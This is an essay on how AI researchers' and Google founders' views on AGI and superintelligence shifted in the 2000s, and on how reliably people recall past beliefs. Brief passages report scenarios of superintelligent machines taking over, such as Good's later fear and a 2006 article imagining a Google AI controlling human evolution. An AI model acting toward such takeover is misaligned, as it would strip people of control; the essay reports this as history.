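# How AI researchers' views on superintelligence changed during the 2000s and 2010s

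## What superintelligence means and what counts as evidence of past beliefs

Superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the first electronic computers, but for most of that time few of the people who built AI systems treated it as a practical prospect. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of leading researchers considered it for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. The panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism" about machines that design ever more intelligent machines (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, describes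 how human-level AI itself went within a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

Many people who lived through this change have since described what they used to believe, but their descriptions do not always match what they wrote at the time. Key terms have also changed meaning, so two people can seem to disagree about the future when they are only using a term differently.

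### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Older texts often call it "human-level AI". Some definitions are narrower or wider, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

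Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the full range of human cognitive abilities, including creating new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so two people with identical expectations could give dates several years apart if they mean different kinds of AGI.

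Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much capability they require. The one at the head of this section follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes. Genewein and colleagues require more than this, a system more capable than large organisations of people. In ordinary talk, the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) have started to merge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. Generality and level of ability are separate properties, though, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

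### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known reason to expect machines to pass the human level comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Turing himself remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. The version that later writers quote is by Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay they usually date to 1965. Its steps are these:

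1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than humans, so it leaves open how to get there from a human-level machine. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. The filmmaker James Barrat reprints this passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

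In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes the levels more carefully. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that AI will come, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

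The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain into a computer does not, because a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

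Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, even an endless series of generations adds only about 21% in total, far short of superintelligence. A researcher could therefore accept human-level AI and still reject the intelligence explosion solely because they doubted the proportionality thesis.

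Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure which case holds. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, progress fades; at 1, it holds steady; above 1, it accelerates. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on limited data. They also list constraints that could still slow progress: scarce computing power and training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months.

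Good's steps do not specify how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. The extreme case is a hard takeoff, an explosion that takes hours, days or weeks. Someone can expect superintelligence and still think a hard takeoff is absurd. Writers also disagree about what counts as an explosion, and some members of the 2009 panel asked for a better definition. Chan and colleagues define it as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also requires that the process run without human intervention past some point.

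Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-chaired the panel, and Sheila McIlraith, another panel member, both co-wrote the 2026 paper. They probably changed their views, but the two documents alone cannot show how much either person's views changed. The 2009 report described the group's overall mood and gave no individual votes, and the 2026 paper describes its own evidence as preliminary.

### Four claims and a separate question

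When a researcher is said to have "believed in superintelligence", any of four claims may be meant:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI may come within decades.
3. AGI would lead on to superintelligence.
4. The speaker's own line of work leads there.

Suppose that Ana, an engineer at a search company in 2008, is sure that someone will eventually copy a human brain into a computer, cell by cell. The copy could do whatever a person can, so she believes that AGI is possible. But she does not expect superintelligence, because she thinks that no other route will work and that a copied brain will find no way to improve itself. She sounds like a believer when asked about "real AI" and like a sceptic when asked about an intelligence explosion. An interviewer who asked the first question in 2008 and the second in 2015 could wrongly report that she had changed her mind.

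Real people can likewise accept one claim and doubt another. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, yet he gave it better than even odds by 2100 and found the step to superintelligence plausible. Whether he believed in AGI "within decades" depends on how many decades the phrase covers. Müller and Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013, asked separately when human-level machines would come and what would follow. Among the 29 highly cited AI authors who answered, the median estimates were a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level machines and a 5% chance within two years.

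The claim about one's own work is the easiest to overlook. Someone who builds speech recognisers may expect AGI within a lifetime but see no connection between it and speech recognition. If they later decide that larger neural networks lead to AGI, they may start talking about AGI at work for the first time, and colleagues may wrongly think they have changed their mind on all four points.

A person can change their mind about whether superintelligence would be dangerous without changing their other views about it. Good opened his essay: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat later obtained, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He still expected the machines to be built, but now thought that international competition would make it impossible to keep them from taking over.

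### Researchers and executives

The large companies at the centre of the change were Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and, after Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind. Before that, DeepMind was a small London start-up, and its founders' statements from that time are evidence of the views of people who had left the mainstream to pursue AGI. OpenAI, which opened at the end of 2015, began as a laboratory rather than a large company. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, came from Google, but most of the founding researchers came from university doctoral programmes. OpenAI is included because some researchers left the large companies to join it, but the views of its early staff as a whole are not evidence of what people inside those companies thought.

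A researcher here means someone who does technical work on AI or directly leads it. Executives are a different group, though the press often quotes them as if they spoke for their scientists. The two groups can disagree. In September 2026, for example, shortly after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI claimed that AGI was here, Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Some people belong to both groups. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, is a scientist who runs a company, so his forecasts may be technical judgements, messages to governments, or both.

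Views also vary by workplace. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found the academics more doubtful of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The sample is small, and 157 other people had declined or not replied. Still, the result suggests caution in comparing the 2009 panel's scepticism with the plans of company laboratories ten years later. Most of the panel worked at universities, so some of the apparent change may be a standing difference between the two kinds of employer.

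### Records made at the time and later accounts

Evidence about past beliefs comes from records made at the time and from later accounts. The records are papers, emails, blog posts, talks, survey answers and reports from the period they describe. The later accounts are memoirs, interviews, biographies and testimony in which people describe beliefs from years before.

Records made at the time are free of hindsight, but they may leave out what researchers believed, because researchers had reasons to keep quiet about AGI. Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". As late as 2012, Müller and Bostrom kept the phrase "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire because it would have linked the poll with particular groups and opinions. So a 2008 machine learning paper that never mentions AGI is only weak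 evidence that its author thought AGI impossible. An explicit statement that AGI is impossible is stronger evidence, though a researcher could also have made one to protect their reputation.

Private messages avoid some of this caution but have another problem. An email to a possible investor, recruit or co-founder is usually meant to persuade, and a writer who wants money or staff has reason to make AGI sound near. Public statements can be slanted in the same way. Hassabis acknowledged in 2026 that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Knowing when someone wrote something therefore doesn't establish whether they fully meant it.

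Later accounts can supply what nobody wrote down at the time, such as private doubts or lunch conversations. But people who know how things turned out tend to remember having thought that outcome more likely than they did. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have measured it in memory experiments. Selection probably makes later accounts even less reliable, because journalists seek out people whose forecasts came true.

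Errors in these accounts need not be large or self-serving. Good's friend Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The 1998 note she later found among his papers shows that he had changed his mind about whether it would end well. She correctly remembered that his view had changed, but was imprecise about how. Goertzel's case is even milder. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that Legg suggested the phrase to him in about 2002, and adds that someone later showed him Gubrud's 1997 article. His memory of Legg's email may be accurate, but he could not have learned from that email who used the phrase first.

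Accounts of the 2009 panel's views changed within a few years. In their report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the group suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". About five years later, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a general sentiment that the subject needed careful study, but not with great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Both descriptions may be fair, but someone who read only the slides would think the panel was more open to the possibility of radical outcomes than its report suggests.

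Biographers add their own interpretation. A magazine profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes Hassabis pausing just before he said "AGI" in an August 2010 talk, as though he had only then realised he was stating his ambition aloud. Anyone in the hall could have noticed the pause, but the writer is guessing at the reason for it.

Some statements about the past can be checked. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in early 2026, "My definition of AGI has never changed," and that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. His older talks and interviews can show whether his definition has changed, but they are much less useful for finding out how likely he privately thought AGI was in a year when he did not say.

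## How reliably people recall beliefs they have changed

Nobody can now measure what an AI researcher privately thought in 2008. Psychologists have studied how accurately people recall past beliefs by recording what people think, waiting for events or arguments to intervene, and then asking the same people what they used to think. The answers are often wrong, but the mistakes tend to follow patterns, so a reader can partly allow for them.

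### Forecasts of President Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked about 120 students in Israel to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The study appeared as a journal article in 1975, and Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, counts it as one of the two studies that launched research on hindsight bias.

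Each student estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The researchers did not tell the students that they would ask again. Between two weeks and six months later, they asked the students to give the same probabilities again or, for any they had forgotten, the ones they would have given at the time. Finally, each student marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

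For outcomes they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For outcomes they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be due to chance.

The errors were large. For outcomes that students thought had happened, the line that best fitted the typical answers, in percentages, was:

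remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

A student who had given a 20% chance to an outcome they later thought had happened would typically remember having said about 61%. For outcomes that students thought had not happened, the line for the remembered probability was 7 + 0.63 × original probability, so a student who had said 80% would remember about 57%, while one who had said 20% would remember almost the same number. The lines for both kinds of outcome are rough because some of their points come from five or fewer answers.

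It is sometimes reasonable to decide after an event that it was more likely than it had seemed. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back. After two reds and two blues, a fair estimate of the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the next ball is blue, the estimate should rise, to about 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. Hindsight bias in memory is the error of believing that one's estimate was already 57% before that ball was drawn.

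Fischhoff and Beyth suggest how this happens. Once people know an outcome, they look for reasons that explain it, and they forget or play down whatever doesn't fit. When they later try to recall their old estimate, they start from what they now believe and adjust too little, so they remember few surprises. The students believed that 10% of the outcomes they had called impossible had happened, yet they remembered very few cases in which something they thought unlikely had happened. Forgetting these surprises also removes a reason to be less confident next time.

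In this study, an event counted as having happened if the student believed it had, and those beliefs often differed from press reports. So the bias probably doesn't require the event to have really happened. A researcher who has become convinced that superintelligence is close may overstate how likely they once thought it was, whether or not it is close.

### Opinions changed by argument

For most people who changed their minds about superintelligence, no single event settled the question, so a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman is closer to their case. They asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including bussing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools racially. About two weeks later, according to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students returned to discuss bussing in groups that were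 either all for it or all against it. Each group included an accomplice of the researchers, who argued the other side persuasively enough to reverse the group's opinion.

The researchers then asked the students what they had originally thought. Students who had opposed bussing remembered being much more favourable than they had been, and those who had supported it remembered being against it. Both groups said that the discussion had, if anything, confirmed what they already believed. A control group that had not joined the discussions recalled its opinions correctly, so two weeks of ordinary forgetting cannot explain the result.

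PsyBlog reports the direction of these errors but no group sizes or scores, so it is unclear how many students remembered holding the opposite of their original view. It also notes that the students did not know anyone was trying to change their minds, and that people may find long-held, emotional attitudes easier to remember. But *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) cites supporting evidence from a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, in which people recalled their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones even just after a shift. Critics have suggested that the order of the experiment's questions may have produced this result.

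People can fail to notice that they changed their minds, and they can also be wrong about why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, of their response, or of the causal link between the two. So when a researcher says that a paper or demonstration persuaded them, a dated record can show that they changed their mind around that time, but the paper or demonstration may have had little to do with it.

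### Two opposite errors

In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people rarely retrieve an old belief directly. They start from what they think now and judge, usually without noticing, whether that kind of belief tends to change. They make the past look too much like the present if they assume the belief is stable, but they can make it look too different if they assume that something must have changed them.

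A researcher who in 2010 put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20% and now puts it at 80% could misremember her earlier estimate in either direction. If she thinks of herself as someone with steady convictions, she may remember having said 60%. If she now believes that a breakthrough in 2012 convinced her, she may remember having said 2%, or having thought the idea ridiculous. Conversion stories of this kind are more dramatic than a move from 20% to 80%, which makes them more appealing in interviews.

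The experiments above concern the first error, remembering the past as too similar to the present. The evidence that people exaggerate change is less direct. Psychologists have found that people who believe personal qualities can develop are more critical of their distant past selves, but not of their recent ones. People's beliefs about change can also shift to suit their situation. Anne Wilson, another psychologist, describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues gave people false test results, leading some to think they had failed and others to think they had done well. They then asked whether a person can change how intelligent they are. The two groups had agreed beforehand, but now gave different answers.

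This makes it hard to correct memoirs with a standard adjustment, because authors may recall their old beliefs as either closer to or further from their current ones than they were. The same author may even do both, claiming to have always believed that AGI was possible while exaggerating how absurd it once seemed that their own work could lead there.

### Executives and other informants

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, studied chief executives, who have more at stake than students recalling a questionnaire. The executives described their firms' current strategies, and two years later they recalled what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases, the recollection did not agree with the earlier report, which Golden had validated. The errors appeared to be systematic. Golden attributes them to faulty memory or to attempts to put past behaviour in a good light, but his data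 do not separate the two.

Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and concluded that "the situation is not so dire". They argued that researchers can use recollections if the question used to collect them is reliable enough, meaning that people answer it consistently when nothing has changed.

If an executive with a perfect memory answered a question with four options correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise chose at random among the wrong answers, two answers about the same strategy would disagree about 35% of the time. These numbers are invented, but such answering errors could account for some of Golden's 58%. His validation of the first report helps, but it doesn't make the second answer more consistent.

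The same problem affects interviews with AI researchers. "Did you believe in AGI back then?" is an unreliable question because it could refer to any of the four claims about AGI and superintelligence. Asking researchers what probability they gave to human-level AI by a certain date should get more consistent answers, although hindsight bias can still distort them.

Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, reviewed several dozen studies that compared what people said about their past with records or observations. They concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". In one study, 192 of 205 British government employees who had taken no sick leave in the past few months said so, but only 74 of the 228 who had taken some gave the right answer. In another, only 56% of people who had signed a petition a little over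 a year earlier said they had.

The figure of one half covers very different tasks, from recalling phone calls to recalling children's illnesses, and much of it concerns small details that nobody had reason to memorise. The errors are also partly predictable. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, used principles of memory organisation to predict which mistakes different kinds of informants would make, and their data strongly supported the predictions. A careful interviewer can therefore do better than discarding half of what people say.

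Bernard and colleagues point out that reports of beliefs are harder to check than reports of behavior. An observer can count a person's phone calls but can't directly observe what the person believes. For a past belief, the closest substitute for direct observation is what the person said or did at the time.

### When memories conflict with each other or with documents

People are poor judges of their own memories in a dispute. In a chapter of *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (Schwarz and Sudman, 1994), Ross and Roger Buehler describe a married couple who agree on every detail of how they met in an airport waiting room except one. He remembers that she chose the seat beside him when many others were empty, while she remembers that it was the only seat left. They have discussed this several times, and neither has changed their account.

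James Karr, a student at Ross's university, studied such disagreements in 1990. He asked undergraduates to describe an incident that they and someone else remembered differently, giving both versions in equal detail, and to rate the accuracy of every line. Students who had not been involved rated the same lines. Both groups trusted the statements on which the two versions agreed. Where they differed, the writers favoured their own version and described their own memory as more vivid and coherent, while the outsiders favoured neither side.

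Vividness is weak evidence that a memory is accurate. Ross and Buehler cite a study of flashbulb memories, which are sharp recollections of how one heard dramatic news. People in the study confidently gave vivid accounts that contradicted their own earlier descriptions. Readers who try to judge which of other people's recollections are accurate usually do only slightly better than chance. A memoir is therefore not more credible just because it describes the exact table at which two founders first discussed superintelligence.

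Historians of science regularly meet this problem, and Hoddeson (2006) devoted a chapter to it, *The conflict of memories and documents*. Many historians give priority to what people wrote at the time. One reason, given in slides from a conference of the European Group for Organizational Studies (EGOS, 2014), is that an interviewer who has not been to the archives can easily take statements at face value. But people choose what to record, according to the same slides. Minutes may list the main points of a meeting and omit the discussion that explains them, so historians should add newspapers, interviews and memoirs where they can.

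A historian writing in Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, likewise reports that some colleagues trust interviews less than documents, and argues that interviews can correct and add to the written record as well as confirm it. This applies to AI companies, where an email may call a project "just search" because its author didn't want to alarm a manager, and only the author could explain that. The explanation would still need checking, since someone who wanted to seem far-sighted might say the same thing.

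### From students and executives to AI researchers

None of these studies asked scientists to recall forecasts about their own field. AI researchers may do better than the students because they had thought about machine intelligence for years, and many published papers they can reread. A person is also more likely to remember a belief that shaped their career than a number they wrote on a questionnaire in class.

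Other differences probably make AI researchers' errors larger. Researchers often describe what they thought ten or fifteen years earlier, whereas the experiments covered gaps of two weeks to two years. They have usually told the story before, to audiences who knew how things turned out. They also have more at stake, since a reputation for foresight can attract money and staff. The chief executives are the closest comparison in these respects, especially for researchers who now run laboratories.

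Technical training probably does little to prevent errors in recall. Bernard and colleagues found that people who routinely kept records of their communications, such as amateur radio operators, recalled them no more accurately than people who did not. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applies the Nixon study to professional analysts, who make forecasts for a living, and observes that these analysts rarely seem very surprised by events, or rarely show it. This is an experienced observer's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that expertise does not eliminate such errors.

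So AI researchers probably make the same kinds of error as the people in these studies, but the percentages don't carry over. For example, it would be wrong to conclude from Golden's result that 58% of the claims in a founder's memoir are false, or to subtract 40 points from every remembered probability.

### Five questions for any later account

A later account deserves more trust the better it does on these questions.

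1. Is there a dated record? Apart from showing what the speaker said, a record fixes when they said it. In one survey that Bernard and colleagues cite, crime victims placed 73% of incidents from the previous three months in the correct month, but only 49% of incidents from up to eleven months before. People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were. A claim that nobody wrote anything down needs checking as well. Folklore had it that the United States built the atomic bomb without paperwork, and the historians of its Atomic Energy Commission found that idea misconceived.

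2. Is there an independent witness? Agreement between two people means little if they have told the story together for years, or if both are relying on the same book. Even strangers can agree because they share the same expectations. Bernard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people leaving restaurants agreed more closely about what the waiters had worn than about what the waitresses had worn, although none of the restaurants had waiters.

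3. Is the detail checkable? Community leaders in rural Mexico were accurate about when their villages got electricity, which was public knowledge, and disagreed about how many of their neighbours usually ate eggs. A reader can likewise find out whether a researcher gave a talk about AGI in 2010, but a correct memory of the talk doesn't prove that the researcher has correctly remembered what they felt about AGI.

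4. What did the speaker gain by the story? After the 1976 US presidential election, 29% of people who had neither registered nor voted told interviewers that they had voted, while only 2% of actual voters denied it. A researcher can gain from seeming to have been right all along. They can also gain from a conversion story, because a former sceptic often makes a more persuasive witness than a lifelong enthusiast. Neither kind of gain proves a story false, though a story that costs its teller something is easier to believe.

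5. Did the speaker hold the view when it was costly? What people do can differ sharply from what they say. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPierre travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 67 hotels and none of 184 restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether these businesses would accept Chinese guests, 92% said no. A researcher who gave up a secure job to work on AGI in the 2000s, when the subject could damage a scientist's reputation, has left stronger evidence of belief than one who first spoke of it after companies had begun paying for the work. The cost depended on the audience, however, since talk of AGI could also help to win over investors.

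## 2000 to 2009: Google's founders expect AI while most researchers doubt an intelligence explosion

By 2000 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were telling interviewers that a perfect search engine would be an artificial intelligence. Most of what they said is recorded in dated transcripts and press reports rather than later recollections, but the statements are brief, and neither man explained exactly what he meant by AI. Most of the statements support the claims that AGI is possible and that search leads to it, and very few concern superintelligence.

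### What Page and Brin said from 2000 to 2006

In October 2000, an interviewer asked Page what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he replied, according to the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. He said such a search engine would understand everything on the Web and exactly what the user wanted, so it could answer any question. Google was "nowhere near doing that now", he added, but could get "incrementally closer". He gave no date for AI and did not mention machines smarter than people. (The month comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was 'nowhere near' the ultimate search*.)

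On 1 May 2002, at Stanford University, Page said that Google's mission would take a while because it was "AI-complete". Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if fully solving it requires solving AI. The transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002) renders the phrase as "I had it complete" and "artificial intelligence" as "our official intelligence". O'Reilly's *Google Speaks* has a readable version.

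Page added that real search means being able to answer any question, "which means you can do basically anything". That is close to the usual definition of AGI, although a machine that can answer any question can't necessarily do physical tasks, such as mending a roof.

Page gave different impressions of how far Google had to go. In another part of the Stanford talk, Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002), he said that Google would "basically understand everything in the world", and that "we do not quite do this yet". Six months later, in an interview that The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer broadcast on 29 November 2002, he said that "we're a long ways from having smart computers" (Michels, in *Google*). He was probably choosing his words differently for students and for television viewers, rather than becoming more pessimistic over the summer.

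In the same broadcast, Brin said that the ultimate search engine would resemble HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, ideally without the "bug" that led HAL to kill the crew. "That's what we're striving for," he said, and he thought Google had come part of the way. HAL can converse, plan and run a spaceship, so Brin was saying fairly clearly that AGI is possible and that search leads towards it. Earlier that year he had told the magazine *Red Herring* that a perfect search engine "would be the mind of God" (recorded in Willison, 2002, *The mind of God*). An all-knowing mind would certainly be superintelligent, but Brin was answering a question about what a perfect search engine would look like, not predicting that anyone would build one.

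Page and Brin also spoke of intelligence beyond the human level. In a 2008 essay for *The Atlantic*, reposted by Dialogic (2008), the writer Nicholas Carr quoted a speech from "a few years back" in which Page said the ultimate search engine is "something as smart as people—or smarter". Carr also quoted Brin telling *Newsweek* in 2004 that a person would be better off with all the world's information attached to their brain, or with "an artificial brain that was smarter than your brain". Both founders evidently liked the idea of machines more intelligent than people. But "smarter" need not mean greatly superior in virtually all domains, and neither founder mentioned machines that design better machines in these remarks.

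In 2006 Page said of Google's progress toward AI that the company was "probably only 5 percent of the way there", according to quotations that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel collected from a blog (Goertzel, 2007, in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*). Page also said in the same talk that technology tends to change faster than people expect, and Goertzel took him to mean that AI could arrive in a few years. If the 5 percent estimate was right, AI could arrive that soon only if progress sped up a great deal, because Google was eight years old and at a steady pace the other 95% would take about 150 years.

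Craig Silverstein, Google's technology director, was less optimistic than the founders. He accepted that AGI was possible but thought it was centuries away. When a journalist asked him in 2004 when a computer would be as smart as a reference librarian, he answered, "I typically say about 200 to 300 years," according to Language Log, a blog by linguists. He was partly joking, since he pointed out that nobody would be able to contradict him by then. But he also had a serious reason, which was that researchers in the 1960s had expected to solve these problems by 2004, and he thought the field was "not very much closer" to understanding language.

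### Page's argument from the size of human DNA

Page gave his fullest explanation on 16 February 2007, in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in San Francisco. James Bowery transcribed the passage a week later for a mailing list about the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text (Bowery, 2007, in *Google Founder*). The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's DNA is the program for the whole person, which includes "booting up your brain".
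2. Compressed, this program takes up about 600 megabytes, less than Windows or Linux.
3. The brain's algorithms are therefore probably not very complicated.
4. So AI will need "a lot of computation" more than it will need clever algorithms.

The figure of 600 megabytes is reasonable. Human DNA has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. With four possible letters, each position carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes before compression. One reader of Battelle Media's *Larry Page on AI* (2007) thought Page's number was, if anything, too high, because much of our DNA seems to carry no useful information.

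The step from a small program to a simple one is weaker, because a short program can still be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 4.8 billion possible files of 600 megabytes, and almost all of them are useless. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the one that builds a human brain, and Page's figure doesn't account for that search.

DNA also isn't the whole program, since a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the resulting brain then spends years learning. Another of Battelle's readers objected that many developmental cues besides DNA go into making a human, and that DNA doesn't run a mind once the mind exists. Bowery made a similar point on the mailing list, arguing that a child starts with what the genes supply, acquires a language and through it a culture, and then builds further on direct experience. Matt Mahoney, another member of the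 list, estimated that an average person is exposed to about one gigabyte of text, which is already more than Page's figure for DNA.

This objection weakens the comparison with Windows more than it weakens Google's prospects. If much of what a mind knows comes from outside, a company with a copy of the Web has a good source of that knowledge. Page seems to have had this in mind, because he said in the lecture that perfect search would be AI "based on everything being on the Web".

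Page's argument doesn't establish that compute was the missing ingredient. A 600-megabyte program might need far more compute than anyone had in 2007, or it might run on an ordinary server once somebody had the right idea. Page didn't estimate how much it would need. He called his view a prediction, a theory and a guess, which seems right. Compute did turn out to matter enormously, so his guess was a good one, but the program's small size still wasn't evidence for it.

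Published versions of the lecture differ on what Page said about how far off AI was. O'Reilly's book quotes him as saying, "I don't think it's that far off." According to *Google Founder Tells AAAS Scientists They Need to Market Better* (2007), he said, "It's not as far off as people think." Bowery's transcript and IBM researcher Modha's note in *Google and AI* (2007) both have an ungrammatical mixture of the two, which is probably what Page said. O'Reilly's version suggests that AI is near. The other means only that AI is nearer than people think, so if his listeners agreed with Silverstein, Page could have said it truthfully while expecting AI in a hundred years.

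Page also said, in Bowery's transcript, that "some people at Google" were really trying to build AI. A year later, Carr's essay described Google itself as trying to build it. *Larry Page unweaves the rainbow his coloured balls* (2007), The Register's report on the same lecture, covered Iraq, elevators and Page's private jet but did not mention AI.

### Dyson and the books "to be read by an AI"

In October 2005, some of Google's engineers invited the historian George Dyson to speak at the company on the sixtieth anniversary of John von Neumann's proposal for a digital computer. Google was scanning library books at the time, and a group of publishers was suing to stop it. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) wrote that one of his hosts told him after the talk that Google was not scanning the books for people to read: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI."

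Dyson published this within about a week, so he had little time to misremember it. But it is one sentence from one unnamed person. The host may have been describing a plan, expressing a hope or making a joke for a guest who had come to talk about the origins of computing. Even if the host was serious, "an AI" could have meant ordinary software, such as a translation program that "reads" books by counting how often words occur together. Google had good commercial reasons to build one. The remark suggests that somebody at Google connected its work with AI, but it doesn't show how capable an AI they had in mind or how many colleagues agreed.

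At a conference in November 2005, a questioner raised Dyson's report with Jeff Levick, Google's director of vertical markets. The news site ZDNet described the company as non-committal, according to Boing Boing. Levick worked on the business side, so his answer is poor evidence about the engineers.

ZDNet soon added a detail that Dyson had not written, identifying the host as a staff member working on book digitisation. In Rough Type's *Your brain on Google*, Carr wrote that he had at first been unsure how serious the speaker was. After reading that Brin had mused about plugging "a little version of Google" into people's brains, he said he was sure. But Brin's remark cannot establish whether someone else was joking.

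In January 2006, CNN Money's *Google Is God* imagined a future Google program called StrongBot that becomes smarter than humanity and takes control of human evolution. The article's footnotes cite Dyson's essay and interviews with Dyson, Ray Kurzweil (the best-known forecaster of a technological "singularity") and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within three months of the remark about scanning books, people outside Google had made it part of a story about a superintelligent machine ruling the world.

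### What Google's researchers were working on

Goertzel, who ran a small AGI company called Novamente, went to Google in May 2007 partly to find out whether it had a secret AGI project, as some of his acquaintances suspected. He mentioned their suspicion to Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who then used it to introduce Goertzel's talk.

In Norvig's story, Page asked him whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI". Norvig agreed and entered "Human-level intelligence" for 2030 in the company's project management software, which he first had to modify because it did not go that far into the future. Within an hour, somebody had added another item for a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

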